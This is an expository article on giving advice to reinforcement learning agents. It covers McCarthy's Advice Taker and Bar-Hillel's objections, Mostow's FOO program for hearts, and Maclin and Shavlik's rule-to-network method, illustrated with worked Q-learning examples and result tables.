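# Giving advice to reinforcement learning agents, from McCarthy's Advice Taker to language models

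## How advice differs from rewards, demonstrations and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward over time. In this field, advice is guidance about how to act that a person or another program gives the agent. The agent can refine or reject the advice as it gains experience. The idea is older than reinforcement learning as a field. In 1958 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people would improve by telling it things. Researchers have since written advice as if-then rules, inequalities, formulas of temporal logic and plain English. In some recent work the advice comes from a language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to write and to follow written requests.

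### Learning from reward alone

In one example, a robot starts in the south-west corner of a floor of five by five squares. A key lies in the north-west corner, and there is a locked door in the south-east corner. The robot has to pick up the key by stepping on its square, then go through the door, which ends the trial. The shortest route takes 12 moves, four north to the key and then eight to the door.

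Reinforcement learning describes such a task in standard terms. The *state* is everything about the present situation that matters for choosing a move, here the robot's square and whether it holds the key, which makes 50 combinations. The *actions* are the four moves north, south, east and west. The *reward* is a number that follows each move: 100 for going through the door, 0 for anything else. Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by a *discount factor*, here 0.9, once for every move that comes before it. From the starting square, the 100 points for going through the door are therefore worth 100 × 0.9¹¹, or about 31.4. A *policy* is the robot's rule for picking an action in each state, and learning means finding the policy that collects the most discounted reward.

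The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the total discounted reward to expect from taking that action there and acting well afterwards. A robot with a correct table of Q-values would need nothing else, since it could take the action with the highest number in every state. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

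Here s is the state the robot was in, a the action it took, r the reward that followed and s′ the state where it ended up. The discount factor is γ, and "max" picks the highest Q-value available in s′. The bracket holds the difference between the old estimate and a newer one based on r and s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the update closes.

Suppose α = 0.5 and every Q-value starts at 0. When the robot first carries the key through the door, it earns a reward of 100 and the trial ends, so the estimate for that move rises from 0 to 0.5 × 100 = 50. In a later trial, the robot takes the same route. Stepping onto the square next to the door earns no reward, but the best Q-value there is now 50, so the estimate for this step rises from 0 to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 50) = 22.5. The robot then goes through the door again, which raises the estimate for that move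 from 50 to 75. With enough repetition, the values settle at 100 for the last move, 90 for the one before it and 81 for the one before that. Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of university course slides, shows the same pattern on a smaller grid.

Learning this way takes a long time. Until the robot happens to reach the key and then the door, every reward is 0, every Q-value stays at 0, and the robot moves at random. The first success changes only one of about 200 Q-values. Each further success along the same route carries the reward back one more move, so it first reaches the starting square on the twelfth success. The environment returns only a number, as Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) observe in their case for advice. The robot therefore gets the same 0 for a good move far from the door as for a bad one.

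Larger tasks make this worse. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, wrote that the methods of the day "typically converge slowly", and Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, turned to advice because training took so many episodes. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, set two simulated footballers against a goalkeeper. Attackers that choose their actions at random score in fewer than 3% of games, so the reward for a goal is rare early in training, and the experiments ran to 25,000 games. In tasks of that size, the learner also doesn't keep a table with one entry per state. It estimates Q-values with a formula or a neural network, and advice can enter through the weights it tunes,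 among other places.

### What counts as advice

Advice gives the learner knowledge before rewards have supplied it. A single sentence of advice, such as "If you do not hold the key, go towards it", applies to every square of the floor, whereas a single reward corrects the estimate for a single move. An advisor can give advice before or during training, and Maclin and Shavlik found that it raised the expected reward at whatever stage they added it. The learner can also overrule advice. In *Advice-based Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues, 2006), it may follow, refine or ignore each piece of advice according to its value.

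The literature often uses the word "advice" for more than guidance that is general, available at any time and open to correction. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) call the usual definition "relatively vague" and give examples. Some papers count evaluative feedback as advice, that is, a verdict such as "good" or "wrong" on something the agent has just done, and a few apply the word to demonstrations. One definition quoted in the survey covers any outside input that the agent could use to change how it explores or what it believes about a policy.

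The survey proposes that advice is any teaching signal that the teacher can communicate without carrying out the task. This definition excludes demonstrations but includes feedback. The survey also distinguishes general advice, which carries all the information needed to use it, from contextual advice, which makes sense only at the moment the teacher gives it. "Go towards the key if you do not have it" is general. "Left!" is contextual, because the learner has to work out from the situation where and when it applies. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) instead separates advice from critique. Critique concerns actions the agent has already taken, while advice says which action to take next, so "move left" counts as advice.

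"Advice" has no single agreed meaning, so none of these definitions is wrong. But when an advisor makes a mistake, what the learner does depends most on whether it is free to disagree, and definitions based on the advice's form or timing leave that out.

### One wish in four forms

Suppose the designer of the key-and-door robot wants to teach it to get the key before going to the door. The designer could do this in at least four ways.

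| Channel | The wish in that form | What the designer must know | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 20 extra points for picking up the key | How 20 points weigh against the 100 for the door | A number, after the move |
| Demonstration | A person steers the robot through the 12 moves | How to do the task with the robot's own controls | 12 pairs, each a state and the move made in it |
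| Hard constraint | Without the key, the robot cannot enter the doorway | That the rule has no exceptions | A shorter list of permitted moves |
| Advice | "If you do not hold the key, prefer moves that bring you closer to it" | Roughly which moves are better, and when | A preference that covers every square, open to revision |

How much an advisor needs to know depends a good deal on the advice language. Maclin and colleagues compare two ways of writing the same football tip. In one, the advisor states that the Q-value of shooting is at least 1 in certain positions, which requires some idea of what Q-values are and how large they usually get. In the other, the advisor states that shooting is preferable to passing in those positions. In the robot example, the first kind of advisor would have to know a figure like 31.4, while the second would only need to know that north is better than east.

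If someone has left the door unlocked, the designer is mistaken and the key is useless. The robot could finish by walking four squares east, which is worth 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9 from the start, compared with 31.4 if it gets the key first.

With the bonus for the key, the outcome hangs on its size. The robot collects it on the fourth move, so 20 points add 14.6 to the value of the long route, for a total of 46, and a robot that learns properly will skip the key. A bonus of 60 points adds 43.7, the long route now comes to 75.1, and the best policy is to fetch a useless key in every trial, for ever. The tipping point is about 57 points. Nothing has gone wrong with the learning in that case; the robot has found the best policy for the numbers it got. Krening and Feigh make the general point that the policy an agent learns is very sensitive to the reward function. (Reward shaping, the practice of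 adding rewards to guide a learner, has its own theory of which additions are harmless.)

A robot that only copies the demonstration will also fetch the key for ever. The demonstration covers only 12 of the 50 states, so the robot has no example to copy if something knocks it off the route. Demonstrations do less harm when they only start the learning. Torrey and colleagues describe Lin's agents as replaying a teacher's sequences to bias the learner towards the teacher's performance. The agent still learns from reward, so it has a chance to do better than its teacher.

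The constraint removes the move through the open door from the robot's list, so the robot earns 31.4 when it could have earned 72.9. More training cannot help, because the robot can never try that move and learn that the rule is wrong.

In principle, advice does better here. Suppose the advice adds 10 points to the starting Q-value of every advised move. If the robot ever walks east to the door without the key, it receives the reward, and over repeated visits the Q-values for that route grow towards 72.9 and outweigh the advice. But the robot is very unlikely to take that route. The learner in Maclin and colleagues explored 2.5% of the time, choosing at random instead of taking the action with the highest estimated value. A robot that explores at that rate, and picks evenly among four moves when it does, will make four exploratory moves east in a row from the start about once in 650 million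 trials. Letting the advice fade with time doesn't solve this, because by then the robot has learned from real rewards that going north is worth 31.4, and nothing it has tried is worth more.

Other mistakes are far easier to correct. If the advice sends the robot to a corner where there is no key, each visit lowers the Q-values of the advised moves (the first update takes a 10 down to 9.5), until even a small value learned from real reward elsewhere exceeds them. So the learner can correct wrong advice when following it leads to poor results. When the advice leads to a tolerable result and away from a better one, the learner has to explore deliberately to discover the better one.

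### When the learner may not disagree

Several well-known systems that look like advice-taking are closer to the third row of the table. *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2001) presents a language in which a designer writes part of an agent's program and leaves the rest open. The language has standard programming features, such as subroutines, interrupts and memory variables, plus a way to mark a choice as unspecified. The agent learns only the unspecified choices.

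For the robot, such a program might contain two subroutines, "get to the key" and then "get to the door". It would leave the individual moves open, except that the first subroutine never enters the doorway. The robot would learn the shortest route for each subroutine but could not learn to drop the first one. Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, state that the learned behaviour "must conform" to the partial program, and they guarantee "optimality among all policies consistent with the partial program". The best policy overall may lie outside that set. The method has no step at which evidence could count against a command, so it treats whatever the designer has specified as correct.

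Some papers classify this work as advice rather than as constraints. Maclin and colleagues list it among advice-taking methods. Torrey and colleagues also call it a form of advice, but acknowledge that it "puts direct constraints on the policies that RL agents learn".

In tests on two versions of a standard simulated taxi task, Andre and Russell report that constraints the learner must obey led to faster learning, better policies and skills that carry over from one problem to another. A designer who is sure of the structure of a task has little reason to make the learner rediscover it. A preference that the learner can discard after a few falls is unsuitable where a single wrong move could do serious harm, as with a staircase at the edge of the robot's floor. Shields, which block an agent's unsafe actions while it runs, are meant for such cases.

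Krening and Feigh offer a different argument for obedience, based on its effect on the teacher. When a person says "go right", their agent drops its own choice, moves right for a set number of steps, then goes back to choosing for itself. It also stores the advice for each state it passed through and follows it again whenever it returns there. Newer advice from the person replaces the stored advice, but the agent's own experience never does. They designed it this way because, in their earlier work, an agent that followed advice only some of the time annoyed people, who felt that it was disregarding them. When participants trained both the new agent and one that learned from praise and criticism, the obedient agent earned more reward and caused less frustration. Krening and Feigh accept that its final policy may be only near-optimal.

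In practice, this agent's "advice" is a set of small commands, each binding in the state where the person gave it and in the states the agent passed through while following it. If someone told it once to go north from the starting square, it would go north from there until somebody told it otherwise. This works well if the aim is a robot that does the job the way its owner wants, but badly if the owner gives it wrong directions.

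### The five steps of taking advice

Building a learner that can use advice or reject it takes more than adding points to some Q-values. In 1981, Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow set out a general framework for learning from advice, which Najar and Chetouani summarise in five steps. Here are the steps for the robot and the sentence "get the key before you go to the door".

1. **Receive the advice.** A person types the sentence, speaks it or writes it as code. The program may also ask. Cardiff University's *Automated Advice Taking*, a page of lecture notes, includes the case of a system that finds a gap in its own knowledge and requests a remedy.
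2. **Represent it.** The program turns the sentence into an internal form, for instance a statement that "holding the key" must come earlier than "at the door".
3. **Make it executable.** The robot has no action called "get the key". It has four moves, so something must work out that without the key, and with the key to the north, the advice favours a move north. The name for this step is operationalization, and Mostow's program for the card game hearts was an early attempt to automate it.
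4. **Integrate it.** The new rule has to join what the learner already holds, which may contradict it. A robot with 1,000 trials behind it has Q-values of its own for that move north.
5. **Judge it.** The learner compares the results of following the advice with what it gets otherwise, and keeps, adjusts or drops the rule.

Najar and Chetouani note that for reinforcement learners, the last three steps often merge into a single process. They sort the methods by where advice enters the learner. Advice can change the rewards, the Q-values or the policy, or it can leave all three unchanged and only bias the choice of action.

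The seven cases differ in who or what carries out each step. In the system that Maclin and Shavlik described in 1994, an observer writes advice in a small programming language, and a compiler turns it into executable rules. These rules become new units in the neural network that estimates the Q-values. Q-learning then handles the judging step, and in Nandivada's summary it "washes out" poor advice as training continues. In other cases, a numerical solver or a language model carries out some of the steps. Krening and Feigh's agent does not perform the fifth step, judging the advice, so the person who gave the advice has to notice that it was bad.

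## McCarthy's Advice Taker and the problem of making advice executable

McCarthy set out his plan for the Advice Taker in *Programs with Common Sense* (1960), the published version of a talk he gave at a 1958 conference in Teddington, England. A teacher would improve the program "merely by making statements to it", in a formal language, about its surroundings and what the teacher wanted from it. The teacher would need little or no knowledge of how the program worked. McCarthy illustrated the plan with the example of a trip to the airport, but he did not implement it. At the end of the paper, he hoped to formalize part of the design before anyone started programming.

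Other programs of the time already worked with formal sentences. The Logic Theory Machine of Newell, Simon and Shaw looked for proofs in logic, and Gelernter's program looked for proofs in geometry. In both, the sentences expressed the mathematics, but the heuristics (rules of thumb about what to try next) were part of the code, so anyone with a better heuristic had to reprogram the machine. McCarthy wanted to write the heuristics in the same language as the facts, so that a person could add one by adding a sentence.

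### Telling before learning

McCarthy's long-term aim was a program that learns from experience as well as people do. Arthur Samuel's checkers program already learned a little, by adjusting the weights it gave to features of a position and by changing its play in positions from which it had lost before. But McCarthy thought that no existing or proposed scheme could discover a principle as abstract as "the opposition" in checkers.

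A machine could in theory learn anything by trying out arbitrary behaviours, represented as neural networks or short programs. McCarthy thought this would be difficult because interesting behaviours are extremely rare among all the possible ones, and a small, useful change in behaviour seldom corresponds to a small change in the network or program. He compared changing the network or program to mutating an animal whose genes were a set of blueprints, which would usually produce a wart or parts that fail to meet. He also wrote that a learning machine needs some concept of partial success, because clear successes and failures come too rarely on hard problems. The key-and-door robot has this problem, since it earns 0 until its first lucky trial.

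McCarthy argued that for a program to learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it". The early versions of the Advice Taker would learn only from what people told them. Once they worked, people might be able to tell the program how to learn from experience.

McCarthy also favored descriptions over commands as a way to instruct programs. People instruct computers mostly with commands, but they instruct each other mostly by describing the situation and adding a few commands about what they want. Commands run faster and assume no prior knowledge. Descriptions let the program use what it already knows, and their order matters less, so a teacher can add something later. For the robot, "go north four times" leads to the key only from the south-west corner. "The key is in the north-west corner" is useful from every square, if the program can work out how to act on it.

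### From the desk to the airport

The Advice Taker was to act on advice by deduction. One routine would take a list of premises and write down every conclusion that follows from them in one step of deduction. Some of these conclusions would be commands, which the program would carry out before starting the cycle again.

In McCarthy's example, he is sitting at his desk at home, his car is also at home, and he wants to go to the airport. The premises below use a comma for "and" and an arrow for "if ... then". The two rules about walking and driving use r, s and t (for region, start and target) instead of McCarthy's x, y and z.

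| Premise | In English |
|---|---|
| at(I, desk) | I am at my desk |
| at(desk, home), at(car, home) | The desk and the car are at home |
| at(home, county), at(airport, county) | Home and the airport are in the county |
| at(x, y), at(y, z) → at(x, z) | If x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z |
| walkable(r), at(s, r), at(t, r), at(I, s) → can(go(s, t, walking)) | If s and t are both in a walkable region r and I am at s, I can walk from s to t |
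| drivable(r), at(s, r), at(t, r), at(car, s), at(I, car) → can(go(s, t, driving)) | If s and t are both in a drivable region r, the car is at s and I am at the car, I can drive from s to t |
| walkable(home), drivable(county) | One can walk around the home and drive around the county |
| did(go(x, y, z)) → at(I, y) | After going from x to y, I am at y |
| want(at(I, airport)) | I want to be at the airport |
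| (x → can(y)), (did(y) → z) → canachult(x, y, z) | If situation x makes action y possible, and y leads to z, then from x, y can ultimately achieve z |
| canachult(x, y, z), canachult(z, u, v) → canachult(x, prog(y, u), v) | If y leads from x to z, and u leads from z to v, then doing y and then u leads from x to v |
| x, canachult(x, prog(y, z), w), want(w) → do(y) | If x holds, doing y and then z leads from x to w, and I want w, then do y |

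The deduction takes eight steps.

1. The home is walkable and contains both the desk and the car. So if I am at the desk, I can walk to the car.
2. The county is drivable and contains both home and the airport, and the car is at home. So if I am at the car, I can drive from home to the airport.
3. If I have walked from the desk to the car, I am at the car.
4. If I have driven from home to the airport, I am at the airport.
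5. From steps 1 and 3, walking gets me from the desk to the car.
6. From steps 2 and 4, driving gets me from the car to the airport.
7. From steps 5 and 6, walking and then driving gets me from the desk to the airport.
8. I am at the desk and I want to be at the airport, so do(go(desk, car, walking)).

The last line is a command to walk to the car, so the program acts on it. The program would have to deduce the drive in a later cycle, but the final premise, as McCarthy wrote it, applies only to plans of two actions. He noted that the system would have to treat a single action as a one-step plan, and that he hadn't yet worked out how.

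The harder problem is how the program finds these premises among everything else in its memory. Running the deduction routine on all of it would take too long, and McCarthy wrote that any intelligence in the Advice Taker would lie in the procedures that choose the premises. He tentatively proposed a filing system. The program first looks for anything filed under the exact goal, being at the airport. Then it looks under the more general goal of getting somewhere, where it finds the rules about walking and driving and an instruction to check where it is now. Finally, it looks under wanting things in general, which supplies the last three premises in the table. It finds the facts about desk, home and county by working upwards from the start and the destination. A short list of "standing orders" controls the search, but McCarthy had not worked out what was on it.

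### Bar-Hillel's objections

The proceedings include the debate that followed. In *Discussion of the Paper*, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel opened it by saying the talk belonged in the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas, which I. J. Good had recently suggested founding. He then went through the airport example.

He first questioned the word "at". If it means something like "in the immediate neighbourhood of", the rule in the fourth row of the table is false, because a chain of neighbours would put everything next to everything else. McCarthy answered that he meant the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it, for which the rule holds. This settles the objection, but it also shows how much the rule depends on the exact meaning of a short symbol.

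Bar-Hillel also found it incredible that "walk to your car" could follow from the premises by sound deduction, since a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might cancel the flight. The example also leaves out time, although the right choice depends on when the traveller has to arrive, how far away the airport is and how fast the car goes. Bar-Hillel had found a real weakness in the last premise, which turns "this would work, and I want the result" into "do it". If someone added premises about taxis, the same rule would also produce a command to call one, and nothing in the example compares the two options. McCarthy replied that he meant the example only as a case for thinking about the kinds of reasoning involved, not as a practical problem. He said that the model oversimplified, but that the conclusion he intended was the walk to the car, not the arrival at the airport.

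McCarthy and Bar-Hillel disagreed about the choice of premises. McCarthy had claimed that nearly all the premises would already be in the memory of a machine that could find its way around as well as a person. Bar-Hillel found this claim either trivial or mysterious. McCarthy explained that he wanted to rule out cheating. A programmer could store "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport", but the machine would then need such a sentence for every pair of places it knew, or thousands for a hundred places, and people clearly don't memorize all of those. Bar-Hillel's larger complaint was that nobody could write a program that would, for any given problem, separate the relevant facts from the rest. He thought this was orders of magnitude harder than finding heuristics for proofs in simple logic. McCarthy agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he held that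 the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties and that the added complexity would be easy to handle once they were solved there.

McCarthy's later account gives some support to Bar-Hillel. McCarthy (1987) wrote that he had never accepted the argument that reasoning by logic must be overwhelmed by possible deductions, because he had always expected the system to accept advice about which deductions to try. From time to time he had tried to write such advice as declarative sentences that would steer a theorem prover, but he did not get the results he wanted. Others worked on parts of the proposal. For instance, *The Advice Taker and GPS* (Huberman, 1965) discussed solving problems in McCarthy's notation with the methods of the General Problem Solver, another program by Newell, Shaw and Simon.

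### Sound logic and a false premise

Oliver Selfridge, an early researcher in machine perception, defended McCarthy by saying that he had never heard of anyone drawing correct conclusions from correct premises, and that the only test was whether the program did what its author wanted. McCarthy replied that he intended the logic to be "faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed".

Suppose a neighbour has borrowed the car, so the premise at(car, home) is false. The eight-step deduction is unchanged, and the program sends McCarthy to an empty driveway. It also has a premise that whoever goes from x to y is then at y, so it concludes that he is at the car and, in the next round, that he can drive. A better deduction routine makes this mistake more reliably. McCarthy's design has a routine that answers the question "where am I", but it has no rule for what to do if the answer conflicts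 with a stored sentence. The false premise stays in memory, and the program repeats the mistake the next day.

The reinforcement learner in the previous section could lower its estimate of a bad move a little after each disappointing result. Sentences in the Advice Taker have no such estimate to adjust, so the teacher has to make the correction. In ordinary logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion, so telling the program that the car is at the neighbour's house doesn't cancel the trip to the driveway. The teacher has to find the old sentence and delete it, which requires some of the knowledge of the program's contents that McCarthy wanted teachers to do without. He later worked on forms of logic in which a conclusion can be withdrawn when new information is added.

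### "Avoid taking points"

In the airport example, the facts are at least about actions the program can take, such as walking from the desk to the car. Most human advice isn't stated in terms of such actions. In hearts, each player in turn plays a card, following the suit of the first card if possible, and whoever played the highest card of that suit wins the trick, which means taking all the cards on the table. Hearts and the queen of spades carry penalty points, and the player with the fewest points wins the game. The obvious advice is to avoid taking points, but this doesn't specify which card to play, and whether a player takes points depends on the cards other players hold.

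Jack Mostow worked on this problem in his 1981 doctoral thesis and with Frederick Hayes-Roth and Philip Klahr at the RAND Corporation. In *Operationalizing Heuristics*, Mostow and Hayes-Roth (1979) defined operationalization as turning expressions that are well defined but not effective into ones that a machine can execute. They planned a system that would take a task description and advice in natural language, translate both, make the advice executable, combine the pieces and then play.

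Mostow's program for hearts, FOO (short for First Operational Operationaliser), did the middle part. *Example Learning System*, a page of course notes from Cardiff University, follows one derivation. A person first writes the advice as an expression in LISP, a programming language for handling symbols:

`(avoid (take-points me) (trick))`

FOO then rewrites it by applying rules.

**Unfolding** replaces a term with its definition. To avoid something during an event is to ensure that it does not happen during that event. A trick is a sequence in which every player plays a card and then the winner takes the trick. After both replacements, the goal is that "I take points" not happen at any stage of that sequence.

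In **case analysis**, FOO considers the stages separately. Nobody takes points while the players are putting down cards, so FOO drops that stage. In the second stage, the winner takes the cards. Unfolding "take points" turns the goal into the requirement that there be no card c1 on the table and no point card c2 such that my taking c2 is part of the winner's taking c1.

**Partial matching** compares "the winner takes c1" with "I take c2" and finds what would make them the same event, which is that I am the winner and the two cards are one card. The expression becomes much shorter:

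`(achieve (not (and (have-points (cards-played)) (= (trick-winner) me))))`

In English, the advice becomes "do not win a trick that has points in it." This is clearer than the original, but a player still cannot follow it, because when choosing a card the player often knows neither who will win the trick nor whether it will have points. A few more steps deal with both problems by changing "has points" to "may have points" and "do not win" to a property of the player's own card. The resulting advice is to play a low card when following suit in a trick that may contain points.

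A player can act on "play low" by looking at their own hand and the table. "Do not win a trick that has points" restates the advice, but the last few steps turned it into "play low", which is a guess about how to achieve it. Suppose an opponent leads the 5 of diamonds, the next player has no diamonds and throws in the queen of spades, and the last player holds the 7 and king of diamonds. Following the rule, the last player plays the 7 and wins the trick, along with the queen's 13 points. The king would also win the trick, so a good player would get rid of it and keep the 7, which is more useful later.

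### What the person did, and what nobody checked

In FOO, a person translated the advice, defined the concepts, and chose which rule to apply and where. The program carried out each rewriting step and made sure it applied the rule legitimately. Choosing the rules is most of the difficulty, because at every point in the derivation several rules apply to several parts of the expression, and most sequences never reach an executable form. *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational* (Mostow, 1983) describes a successor named BAR, which looked for rules that would bring the expression closer to an executable form and planned in a simplified version of the problem first. This cut the number of alternatives by a factor of 1,000 compared with an earlier operationalizer, but a person still had to choose among the remaining plans.

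*Knowledge Acquisition, Knowledge Programming, and Knowledge Refinement* (Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow, 1980), a RAND report from the wider project, described a cycle in which a person supplies the initial knowledge and the results of using it lead to refinements. FOO covered only the first half of that cycle. It had no games to learn from, so it could not discover that following the advice "play low" had lost a player the hand.

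FOO also could not detect faults in the advice itself. In many versions of hearts, a player who takes every penalty card in a hand comes out ahead, which players call shooting the moon. "Avoid taking points" is therefore bad advice for someone with a strong enough hand, but FOO would still rewrite it into an executable rule, and a player who followed that rule would do worse.

Mostow's thesis contains executable versions of 11 pieces of advice for the card game hearts. Nearly two decades later, Fürnkranz, Pfahringer and colleagues wrote in *Learning to Use Operational Advice* that they knew of no program that had used these rules to play the game. One reason is that the rules do not determine a move. Some, such as "get the lead", suggest cards to play, but they may suggest several cards or even the whole hand. Two rules can also recommend entirely different cards. Other rules only describe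 the situation, such as whether the queen of spades has already appeared.

Fürnkranz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to work out how much each suggestion should count. Their simpler learner described the game with nine yes-or-no facts, which makes 512 possible situations. It kept a table with a weight for each of nine card-choosing rules in each situation, 4,608 weights in all. It scored each card by adding up the weights of the rules that proposed it. If "flush the queen" weighed 0.9 and "get the lead" 0.3, a card that both proposed would score 1.2. After each trick, it moved the weights of the rules behind its last card towards its estimate at the next trick, or, after the final trick, towards the result of the game. A second learner used a small neural network instead of the table.

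They trained three copies of the network against one another, then entered each in a tournament of 100,000 games against two other players, one that chose legal cards at random and one that used the same rules without learning, giving each rule one vote. Fewer points are better, and over the three tournaments the random player averaged about 7.0 points a game, the voting player 4.3 and the learners 3.6. So most of the gain over random play came from Mostow's rules, even with crude voting, and learning when to trust them added a smaller but consistent amount. The gaps are not independent, since points that one player avoids usually go to another.

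In this system, experience can finally weaken advice, because a rule that keeps leading to bad results loses weight in the situations where it fails. Experience still can't create a new rule. Fürnkranz and colleagues found that their learners levelled off at almost the same score under different kinds of training, and they took this as a sign that the advice limited how much the learners could improve. None of the rules covers shooting the moon, which means taking every point. The nine facts also leave out which cards the player holds, so the learner could not tell the rare hand that calls for this from an ordinary one.

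## Maclin and Shavlik's rules inserted into a neural network, 1994 to 1996

Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin built a learner that could revise the advice it was given. The advice became part of the neural network that estimated the Q-values, so ordinary training could change a rule's conditions as well as its influence. In the hearts player that Fürnkranz and colleagues built a few years later, experience could change how much each of Mostow's rules counted, but not the rules themselves. *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1994) presented the first version of the system. Maclin and Shavlik later named it RATLE (Reinforcement and Advice-Taking Learning Environment) and added further experiments in 1996.

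### The game and the advice language

The agent played on a seven-by-seven board in a game similar to Pengo, a 1982 arcade game in which a penguin slides blocks of ice at its pursuers. It collected rewards, avoided enemies and could destroy an enemy by pushing an obstacle into it. Its nine actions were moving or pushing in each of the four compass directions and doing nothing. Each game started on a new random board and ended when an enemy caught the agent or after 500 steps.

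The agent, which has no map, divides its surroundings into sectors and measures the percentage of each sector filled by each type of object. These percentages are the network's inputs, and its outputs are nine Q-values, one for each action.

A person, called the observer, watches the games and can write a suggestion at any time. Gustafson (2000) considered this the 1994 paper's main strength in *Paper Review #5*, written for a university course. Most ways of building in knowledge need nearly perfect knowledge before learning begins, whereas an observer can wait until the agent does something foolish and then write a rule about it. Nandivada's slides include two examples of advice, a two-step plan and a loop. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

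| Advice | In English |
|---|---|
| `IF An Enemy IS (Near ∧ West) ∧ An Obstacle IS (Near ∧ North)` | If there is an enemy close by to the west and an obstacle close by to the north, |
| `THEN MULTIACTION MoveEast MoveNorth END` | go east, then north. |
| `WHEN Surrounded ∧ OKtoPushEast ∧ An Enemy IS Near` | When the agent is hemmed in, has something to the east that it can push, and has an enemy close by, |
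| `REPEAT PushEast MoveEast` | keep pushing east and then stepping east |
| `UNTIL ¬OKtoPushEast ∨ ¬Surrounded` | until there is nothing to push or the agent is free. |

The plan takes the agent away from the enemy and around the obstacle. The loop digs a way out.

This advice is much closer to the agent's actions than "avoid taking points" was to a choice of card. "Near" and "West" refer to groups of sectors, and "MoveEast" is one of the nine actions. A compiler translates the advice, but somebody has to define each special term, such as "Surrounded", and the system could not use advice like "don't get trapped". Maclin and Shavlik therefore left most of the operationalization problem to the observer and concentrated on the later steps of advice taking, where the rule is combined with what the learner already knows.

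### How a rule becomes a unit

A neural network consists of units joined by weighted links. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights of their links, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and converts the total x into an output between 0 and 1 with the function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The output is near 1 when x is well above 0 and near 0 when x is well below 0. Units between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden units. Training normally starts with small random weights and adjusts them.

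Shavlik's group already had a method for starting from rules instead. Towell and Shavlik's *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* presented KBANN, which takes approximately correct rules and builds a network with the same structure. They designed it for classification, and it did well at tasks such as finding genes in DNA.

KBANN turns the rule with two conditions, "enemy near and west" and "obstacle near and north", into one hidden unit with a weight of 4 on each of its two links and a bias of −6. For simplicity, each condition here is an input of 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not.

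| Conditions that hold | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 | 0.88 |
| One | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
| Neither | −6 | 0.002 |

The unit therefore behaves like a soft "and". For n conditions the bias is −4 × (n − ½), which puts the threshold halfway between all the conditions being true and all but one being true. For an "or", the bias is −2, so one true condition is enough to bring the output to 0.88.

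*Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1994) gives three rules that build on one another: a holds if b and c do, b holds if d, e and f do, and c holds if f and g do. When d, e, f and g are all true, the units for b and c each output 0.88. The unit for a then receives 4 × 0.88 + 4 × 0.88 − 6 = 1.05 and outputs only 0.74. Another layer of the same kind would output about 0.48, which is no longer a clear yes. The outputs therefore weaken with each layer of rules unless someone adjusts the weights to compensate.

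KBANN also adds links that no rule mentions, from the other inputs to the new unit, with weights at or near zero. These links have little or no effect at first, but they let training add conditions missing from the rule.

### How the unit changes what the agent does

Maclin and Shavlik extended this method to a Q-learner and made it incremental, so they could add a unit to a network partway through training. The new hidden unit is placed alongside the existing ones and linked to the output for the recommended action.

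Suppose the existing units give moving east a Q-value of 0.3 and moving south, the best alternative, a Q-value of 0.5. The new unit has a link of weight 0.5 to the "move east" output. When both conditions hold, the estimate for moving east becomes 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.74, so an agent that picks the highest value goes east. When only one condition holds, the estimate is 0.36 and the agent still goes south.

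The agent does not have to follow the rule. If the other units had put the value of moving south at 0.8, the agent would have ignored the advice from the start.

The two-step plan needs a memory of the previous step. Once the agent has moved east, the obstacle is no longer to its north, so the rule's condition is false and nothing in the current inputs would make the agent turn north. Maclin and Shavlik therefore gave the network the previous action and the previous outputs of certain hidden units as extra inputs. A second unit raises the Q-value of moving north if, one step earlier, the first unit was on and the agent moved east.

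With the same weights of 4 and bias of −6, the second unit's total is 4 × 0.88 + 4 − 6 = 1.52, for an output of 0.82. If the agent did not move east, perhaps because it made a random exploratory move, the output is only 0.08 and the plan ends. The agent can drop a plan halfway because each step adjusts a Q-value separately.

A loop uses the same memory. The "push" stage becomes active when the WHEN conditions hold, or when the agent has just finished the "move" stage and the UNTIL conditions don't yet apply. An "or" unit joins these two triggers. The "move" stage becomes active when the agent was in the "push" stage one step earlier and did push. An observer can also extend a term that is already in the network. The network then keeps the old definition and joins the new one to it.

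### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, Maclin and Shavlik trained agents for 1,000 games, gave them one of four pieces of advice and trained them for another 2,000. The baseline agents trained for 3,000 games without advice. Nandivada gives these averages:

| Advice | Total reinforcement | Enemies destroyed | Rewards collected | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
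| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

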